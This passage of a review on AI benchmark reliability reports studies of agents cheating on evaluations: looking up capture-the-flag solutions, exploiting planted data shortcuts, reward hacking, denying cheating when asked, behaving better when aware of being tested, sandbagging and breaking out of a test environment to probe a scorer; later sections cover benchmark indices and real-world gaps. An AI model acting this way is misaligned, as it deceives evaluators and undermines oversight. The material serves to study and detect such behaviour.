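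### Looking up the answers to a hacking test

Kouremetis and colleagues measured how often agents cheat on Cybench, a benchmark that developers use. It consists of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string. The challenges come from past competitions, and people have published solutions to many of them online. The researchers gave 22 models web access and 23 of the challenges, then checked every transcript (the record of what the agent did) to see whether the agent had searched for solutions or tried to find the hidden string in the test's own files.

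With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The researchers then repeated the test twice, once with a short instruction to solve the challenge legitimately and once with a severe instruction that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The table gives the number of tasks passed out of 23, with the number passed without any sign of cheating in brackets.

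| Model | No instruction | Standard instruction | Severe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15) | 17 (17) | 16 (16) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (3) | 11 (10) | 10 (10) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 (7) | 6 (3) | 9 (9) |

Kouremetis and colleagues treat the 15-point gap between all passes and clean passes as inflation, and say that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold. Their own results suggest that this is too much. Claude Opus 4.8 passed only eight tasks cleanly when nobody had told it not to cheat, but 20 when somebody had. Evidently it had been looking up answers to challenges it could solve. Across the 21 models with valid runs in both conditions, the pass rate without an instruction was 42.4%, and the clean pass rate with the standard instruction was 36.0%. On that comparison, cheating added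 about 6 points. (Each model tried each task only once per condition, and the researchers estimate that a model's total can vary by about four tasks by chance.)

Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating. One found it in about 0.3% of logs and another in 3.4% of successful attempts, compared with 37.1% of successful attempts for Kouremetis and colleagues. A likely reason for the higher figure is that they counted any search that named the competition, even if it didn't turn up a solution. They also gave no warning against cheating in the first condition, while other evaluators may include one by default. They counted cheating in failed attempts too, but this doesn't explain the gap between 3.4% and 37.1%, which both cover only successful attempts.

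Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

### Shortcuts planted in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) studied cheating that doesn't involve tampering with the grading program. They asked agents to build models that predict a number or a label from a table of data, and to get the best score they could on a public test set. The researchers had planted a shortcut in the public data and removed it from a hidden test set.

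In one task, each row of the table describes an entity, such as a user or a device, with 50 measurements $x$. The number to predict is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

The first term is a weighted sum of the measurements, and an agent can learn the weights from the training data. The second is an offset specific to entity $e$ and unrelated to the measurements. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can recover an entity's offset by averaging that entity's past values. This doesn't work on the hidden test, where every entity is new. A second task has near-copies of test rows in the training data. In a third task, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can beat 50%.

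Two language models judged the results and classed 57.1% of runs across seven agents as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with entities, 72.5% on the task with near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips.

The judges were instructed to count a run as reward hacking even if ordinary optimisation had led the agent to the shortcut. The first version of the prompt asked only for the best score, and a company forecasting next month's orders from an existing customer would naturally look at that customer's past orders. Many of these runs were therefore poor science but not dishonest. The results from the second version are more informative, because it warned the agents against this kind of overlap. With the warning, the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, which accounted for much of the change, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 points. Some agents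 recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the validity of its method in about a third of its reward-hacking runs and still submitted the result.

A low cheating rate can mean that a model hardly attempted the task. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, but more than half of its runs contained no logged experiment. Among runs with a logged experiment, the rate was 46.8%.

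A warning worked much better on Cybench because the instructions there forbade specific actions, such as searching the web for a solution, and an agent can easily tell whether it is about to take one. In BaitBench, the agent has to recognise that a pattern in the data is a shortcut and then accept a worse score. Stricter wording also worked on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no model can pass without violating the specification. Kouremetis and colleagues report that it cut cheating there from over 85% to as little as 1%.

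### Why cheating rates differ so widely

The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test puts 20 models through 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which the agent cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. Two newer Google models cheated much less often, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

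These numbers can't be compared directly with BaitBench's 57.1%, because the tests count different things. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a serious fault in an assistant, but it has little in common with averaging an entity's past values in a table. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the models are newer and developers have worked on the problem, but the numbers don't show that the problem has nearly gone away at the leading companies.

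How often models are found to cheat depends at least as much on their opportunities to cheat as on how cheating is defined. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that leading models cheated in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks and in over 30% on research engineering tasks, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. A task with a numerical score to raise and a grading program the model can access offers more ways to cheat than one with a clear right answer.

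A cheating rate, like other benchmark scores, depends on which situations the evaluators chose. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were level in Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results from another benchmark of tempting situations, in which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

### When the model is told that it is being tested

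Cheating is also hard to measure because a model may behave differently when it knows it is being measured. In November 2026, peralice added one line to the start of a prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

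The work covers one environment, tested over a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line might also have worked as a reminder to behave well, much like the instructions on Cybench, rather than by revealing a test. Comparing it with a line that asks for honest work without mentioning a benchmark would help separate the two explanations.

If the finding holds up, it weakens every cheating rate measured in a setting that a model can recognise as a test. Suppose the model recognises the test unaided in a share $d$ of runs, and cheats at a rate $c_T$ in those runs and $c_R$ in the others. The evaluator measures

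$$r = d\,c_T + (1-d)\,c_R,$$

but someone using the model for real work would experience something closer to $c_R$. If Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test in 30% of the runs without the extra line, and recognising it had the same effect as being told, then $c_R$ would be $(0.34 - 0.3 \times 0.07)/0.7$, or about 46%. Nobody knows the real value of $d$ for this environment. As models get better at spotting tests, $d$ will rise and the measured rate will fall, even if their conduct in real use stays the same.

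Claude Fable 5.2's low cheating rate also didn't carry over to an ordinary flawed benchmark. When peralice gave it a Terminal-Bench task with known weaknesses that nobody had planted as a trap, it exploited them. The model may have become better at avoiding situations that look like traps without becoming much less inclined to cheat.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that awareness of being tested is common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from that model's behaviour tests, readings of its internal state linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, a related model, was 36%. cheema objects that the report gives almost no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct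 for it.

Models can also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging, so a model that scores low on a test of dangerous abilities may still have them.

### Isolation, hidden checks and transcript review

The most reliable remedy is to isolate the agent from the grader. This means running the grader outside the agent's environment, removing answers and project history from that environment, and cutting off internet access where the task allows. In the BenchJack audit, the benchmarks that stayed secure after repair were the ones that had strong isolation from the start. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a separate study of tool-using agents in which hardening the environment reduced exploits by 87.7%.

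Isolating an agent from the internet makes a test less realistic, because many real tasks require internet access. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, apparently more to find out how the automatic scorer worked than to steal answers, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

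Hidden checks are good at catching shortcuts that don't generalise. In BaitBench's coin-flip task, the median gap between public and hidden accuracy was 25 points for runs that the judges had classed as reward hacking and half a point for the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. But hidden checks can't catch an agent that has copied a correct solution, such as a bug fix from the project's history, because a correct solution passes the hidden tests too.

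Evaluators can also plant shortcuts in a benchmark and use a program to detect when a model takes them, so that nobody has to judge whether it cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts Terminal-Bench in this way. The resulting count is reliable only for the planted shortcuts, and a model that recognises traps may avoid them.

Reading the transcripts can catch copying as well as tampering. The difficulty is their length. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a benchmark from Meta made up of 169 transcripts of cheating research agents. Each averages 264 commands, and typically only one of them is the cheat. Meta asked language models to find it and scored them with

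$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged commands that really were cheating and $R$ is the share of cheating commands that the model flagged. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100. Some models missed many cheats, and others flagged many innocent commands. Finding the exact command is harder than deciding whether a run was honest, which is often all an evaluator needs, and most of the cheats were ones the researchers had inserted into clean transcripts.

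Kouremetis and colleagues had similar trouble. Their language-model judge missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a program that searched for suspicious patterns and had a person settle the disagreements. None of the four companies in the study that publish cybersecurity evaluations says it audited the results for cheating. Anthropic does exclude cheated attempts from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores.

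Evaluators who find cheated passes have to decide how to count them. Claude Opus 4.8 would score 19 out of 23 on Cybench if they counted as passes, but 8 if they counted as failures. Evaluators can't tell from either score whether the model could have done those tasks honestly. To find out, they have to close off the shortcuts and run the tasks again.

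## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Many of the faults described so far belong to one benchmark, so an obvious remedy is to average the scores from many. How well this works depends on whether the faults are independent. Suppose the error in each of $n$ scores has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of $\rho$. The error in the average then has variance

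$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If the typical error on one benchmark is 6 points, averaging ten benchmarks reduces it to 1.9 points when the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of the average is still 3.6 points, and adding more benchmarks can't bring it below 3.3. Averaging dilutes problems that affect a single benchmark, such as a faulty answer key or the rephrased GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data. It doesn't reduce the inflation when a developer trains a model on the format of every well-known benchmark, because that raises all the scores together.

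### Three models and no winner

Combining results is difficult even when every score is correct. Suppose models A, B and C take three tests. On coding, they finish in the order A, B, C. On mathematics the order is B, C, A, and on reading it is C, A, B. A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Whichever model an evaluator calls best, another beats it on most of the tests. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785 for elections, with voters in place of tests.

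The evaluator could count wins instead. Each model wins three of its six comparisons, so all three tie. But if C's developer withdraws it, A beats B on two of the three tests and takes first place, although nothing about A or B has changed.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that some trouble of this kind is unavoidable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem with tests as the voters. If there are at least three models and three tests, no method of turning the tests' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

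- It produces a ranking for every possible combination of results.
- It puts one model above another whenever every test does.
- No single test settles the order regardless of the others.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.

Majority comparison violates the first condition because it produces a circular ranking in the example. Counting wins violates the last condition because including C affects how A compares with B.

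HELM, a collection of language-model tests from Stanford, ranks models by the share of comparisons with other models that they win. Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on each of 11 leaderboards that use this method, then searched for the set of weaker models whose addition would most change the order of the top models. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one top model could move by half the length of this shortened list or more. This is a worst case, and on seven of the 11 leaderboards the shortened list had only about five models, so half its length was two places.

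### How the weights pick the winner

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averaged scores, because an average uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. But anyone who averages scores has to decide how much a point on one test is worth relative to a point on another. The invented scores below keep the three earlier rankings.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Reading | Equal weights | Half on coding | Half on reading |
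|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 60 | 80 | 74.7 | **77.0** | 76.0 |
| B | 72 | 84 | 72 | **76.0** | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| C | 60 | 72 | 90 | 74.0 | 70.5 | **78.0** |

A software company might reasonably put half the weight on coding and choose A, while a publisher might put half on reading and choose C. Equal weights favour B, but they are no more neutral than the other weightings, and they don't give the tests equal influence. If all the leading models score between 95% and 97% on one test and between 20% and 80% on another, the second test will almost entirely determine their ranking.

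Leaving a test out of an index gives it a weight of zero, so the choice of tests matters in the same way as the choice of weights. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked 55 models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders for the top three places. Many of the models were variants of one basic design, so some of this variation probably comes from score gaps too small to be meaningful. On Long Range Arena, a set of tests for models that handle long inputs, leaving out one task at a time produced three different winners.

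Zhang and Hardt measured how much such instability depends on the variety of the tests. They imagined replacing part of a test's answer key with random labels. If a share $\alpha$ of the labels stays correct, a model's score changes from $s$ to $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)p$, where $p$ is the score on random labels. The models keep their order on that test, but the gaps between them shrink, so the test counts for less in the average. They then looked for the noise levels that would change the overall ranking most, which is in effect a search for the most disruptive test weights.

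The six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models, disagreed with one another a great deal, and the worst weights reversed the order of 54% of all pairs of models. On GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, the tests mostly agreed, and the worst weights reversed 11% of pairs. Across the benchmarks in the study, the correlation between disagreement among tests and instability of the ranking was 0.96.

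Those weights were extreme, since the noise could remove about 99% of a test's influence. When every test had to keep at least half its influence, the worst case for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13% of pairs. The trade-off is also partly arithmetic, because no weighting can change the order if all the tests produce the same ranking. An index made of a hundred copies of one test would be perfectly stable but contain no more information than that test.

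### Why one number works as well as it does

Circles like the one with A, B and C can arise only when tests disagree, and AI benchmarks mostly agree. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found strong positive correlations across 39 models and 14 benchmarks.

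These correlations depend partly on how wide a range of models is included. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so including old models raises the correlations. A buyer choosing between this month's leading models needs the correlation among those models, which may be much lower.

Psychologists have studied the same pattern since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a general factor, $g$, lay behind all the results. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of his work, explains many correlated scores by a few quantities that nobody observes directly. With one factor, and with scores rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

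$$x_{mb} = \lambda_b f_m + e_{mb}.$$

Here $f_m$ is the model's level on the common factor, $\lambda_b$ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly its scores depend on the factor), and $e_{mb}$ is the part of the score specific to that benchmark. If the specific parts are independent, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 will have a correlation of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains is the square of the loading, which is 81% for the first benchmark and 64% for the second. Analysts estimate the loadings from the correlations.

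If every benchmark had the same loading, a correlation of 0.68 would mean that one factor accounted for about 68% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports a similar figure, 66%, from an analysis of 591 open models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ordinary factor analysis needs a fairly complete table of scores, and developers seldom test old models on new benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They borrowed a solution from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Its two-parameter formula gives the chance that a student answers a question correctly. Epoch AI uses the same formula for a model's expected score on a whole benchmark:

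$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer estimates all these numbers together from the scores. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that were scored on both.

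Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Rearranging the formula gives

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

for a model that scores $s$. A score of 80% would therefore suggest a capability of about 152 on ARC-AGI but about 163 on WeirdML. A plain average would treat the two scores as equal.

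The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures everything else against those two. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be rated, because scores near 0% or 100% hardly distinguish one level of capability from another. In mid-2026 the index covered 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The best evidence for the index is that it predicts a result it was not built from. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to fit a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from capability, then tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. A few single benchmarks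 did better than the index, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data. However, capability and time horizons have both risen over the years, which would produce much of this agreement even if the index were poor at separating models of the same age.

The index is least reliable for comparing models with similar scores. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on the scale that Ho and colleagues used. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so that gap represented less than five months of progress. Among models that close, differences in specialisation can easily outweigh differences in the general score. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*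 calls this second dimension "Claudiness".

The method also still depends on people choosing which tests to include. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new questions. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low rating despite being excellent in its own field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are more useful to someone who needs a model for one of those fields.

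### An index with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis takes the simpler approach of choosing the weights for its Intelligence Index itself. Version 4 averaged ten evaluations in four categories (agents, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning), each weighted at a quarter. These weights are easy to understand, and readers who disagree with them can recalculate the index from the component scores. But giving scientific reasoning a quarter of the weight is a judgement about what matters, and no statistical analysis could show that it is correct.

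The company replaced that version with version 5 in October 2026. When an index changes its tests or weights, a model's rating can change even though the model hasn't, so ratings from different versions aren't comparable. An index still has to replace its tests regularly because old ones saturate. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field is much better at raising scores than at creating meaningful tests for the most advanced models.

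### What the common factor might be

A factor summarizes correlations, which can have several causes. Kearns argues that the general factor in language models is largely a proxy for their size. Kearns analyzed the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared.

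Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities model", in which an AI model's size influences several abilities and each ability affects scores through an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor split into three, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks that need common sense, such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on multi-step tasks.

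The results support this argument only in part. Size explained less than half of the variation in the dominant factor. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so a good deal of agreement remained. The three-part split seems to come from the shape of the curve, because the factor still split in almost the same way when Kearns used the curve but left size out. The structured model predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

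Even if size caused all the correlation, the general factor could still be real, because larger models might be better at most things. The more serious problem is that developers' habits may also create the general factor. A company with more money can improve its model's coding, mathematics and general knowledge at the same time, so these abilities will rise together without depending on one another. If another company spent everything on coding, its model's index rating would be a poor guide to the model's mathematical ability.

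A high percentage of variance explained also applies only to the tests in the index. If none of them measures whether a model notices that a user's request is based on a mistake, the factor could explain 90% of the variance and still provide no information about that ability. Dropping tests whose scores correlate weakly with the rest would usually raise the percentage but make the index narrower. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and cover only a small part of economically useful work.

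### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

The common factor causes a particular problem for safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each model a capability score, calculated from the main factor in results on ordinary benchmarks. Results on many safety benchmarks closely followed that score, including those on TruthfulQA and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no safety work, and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

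How closely a score tracks capability can depend on the metric. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated strongly with capability, while calibration error correlated much less. The likely reason is that the expected Brier score includes a $p(1-p)$ term, where $p$ is the model's probability of answering correctly. This term doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, and it shrinks as $p$ approaches 1, so a more knowledgeable model gets a better Brier score even if its stated confidence is no more accurate.

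More capable models score as less safe on some tests, such as WMDP, where they know more of the hazardous material.

A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate closely with capability. To avoid repeating a popular false belief, a model has to know that it is false, so some of the improvement on TruthfulQA is a real benefit of capability. But the score alone can't show whether a safety method worked. To test that, researchers have to compare models of about equal capability, or subtract the score that a model's capability would predict from its actual score.

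### When a score deserves the name of an ability

The agreement between benchmarks that justifies a single index also weakens claims about what each benchmark measures. If a mathematics test measures mathematical ability in particular, its results should agree with those of other mathematics tests (convergent validity) and agree clearly less with results from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Epoch AI's medians of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them meet the first condition easily but the second only narrowly. This makes it harder to say that a "reasoning benchmark" measures reasoning and not just general test performance.

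*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that more data can't settle this without a theory. A nomological network is a set of stated relations between an ability, other abilities and things researchers can observe. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. For reasoning, the network might link the ability to continuing number sequences, judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and planning several steps ahead. It would also predict how strongly reasoning should correlate with working memory or stored knowledge. Researchers would build the network first, then write tests for each narrow task, then check whether the scores show the predicted pattern. Doing well on number sequences alone would not be enough to show that a model can reason.

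Freiesleben considers two other ways of deciding whether a test measures an ability. One is to check whether the ability exists inside the model and causes its answers, but research on the inner workings of language models has so far mostly explained narrow behaviours, such as how a model does addition. The other, Messick's approach, is to check whether the evidence justifies a particular use of the score. Freiesleben finds this approach too vague about what an ability like reasoning means.

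Freiesleben suggests basing the network at first on the leading theory of human mental abilities, because people who read that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they would for a person. That theory may not fit language models well. The study of 591 open models began with categories from it, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. According to Kearns, sorting the tests into those categories did not produce an acceptable fit, and the analysis ended with the general factor and one mixed factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Freiesleben accepts that a network for language models may have to differ from the human one. Until researchers have built and tested such a network, a benchmark's name describes its questions better than it describes the ability behind the answers.

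## Comparing test scores with results in use

Most people who read a benchmark score want to know how well the model will do when someone uses it for real work. Researchers have compared scores with results in use in medicine, software and biology, and the results were mostly worse than the scores suggested. The test may have overstated the model's ability, in which case the model would fall short even when working alone. The model may also have been as good as its score, while the people using it left out important details or ignored good answers. Or the work may have required something the test didn't cover, such as manual skill. Several of these can be true at once, and each needs a different fix.

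### Chatbots and symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Between August and October 2024, they asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in scenarios such as being a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

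The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with how often each model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant.

| Model | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

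Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If participants using the models named one in a third of cases, the control group would have named one in about 47%.

The success rate for identifying conditions fell in two stages, the first from about 95% to 69% when the models had to get the facts from a person. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants supplied it later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek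 emergency care.

The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were right, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Some of this drop comes from the scoring, which gave credit for naming at least one relevant condition. Participants listed only 1.3 conditions each, so they had fewer chances to include a relevant one.

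Poor communication explains most of the gap in identifying medical conditions, but much less of the gap in deciding what to do. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, so a participant who followed their advice exactly would still often have been wrong. The models' high scores on medical exams had overstated their ability to judge urgency.

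Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. They first used 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. Scores above 80% on these questions sometimes corresponded to success rates below 20% among participants. They also had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

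The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. The models are now two years old, and a newer chatbot might ask for the missing symptoms without prompting. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. They also cite studies in which radiologists and other physicians did worse with AI help than the AI did alone, so medical training may not solve the problem either.

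### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

SWE-bench counts a task as solved when the project's tests pass. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also want code that is readable, documented and consistent with the rest. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its proposed code changes, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to use. They estimated that fixing the four would take an average of 26 minutes each. The original programmers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical task, so the agent's work was useful even though it was incomplete.

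Four patches are too few to generalise from, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. METR (2026) improved on both points in March 2026, with four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch, and some were human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure:

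$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with an accepted patch}}{0.68}.$$

A model with acceptable patches on 34% of tasks therefore counts as 50%. On this scale, acceptance was 24 points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. The gap was 35 points without the adjustment. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project.

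Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had overstated the models' ability. Maintainers rejected others for their style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and it doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

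The tests also sometimes reject code that works, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. METR's maintainers saw this in only one of the 27 tasks they checked for it, but OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing.

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. Across the five models, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when only the leading model of each period is included, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. The newest model in the comparison is from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

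### Developers with and without AI

METR has also measured how AI affects programmers' speed. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI, usually Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor Pro. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without help.

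The review of patches makes this result less surprising, since developers lose time repairing code that works but isn't acceptable. The setting also mattered, because these developers knew their projects very well and large, mature projects have strict standards. A newcomer, or someone starting a small project, might have gained more from the same tools.

A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some wouldn't take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that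 would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put people off as well. The missing tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most, so the true time saving was probably larger than the trial measured.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for evidence of this in the tasks that developers did submit. The speedup was 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The larger speedup on those tasks fits METR's explanation, but it doesn't show what the speedup was on the tasks that developers didn't submit.

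Asking people directly gives much higher figures. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display that would once have taken much longer, even though the display doesn't matter much to the project.

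There are good reasons to doubt these answers. In the first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Seven respondents reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. AI probably saves developers more time now than in early 2025, but none of these figures is a reliable estimate of how much.

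### Written biology tests and laboratory work

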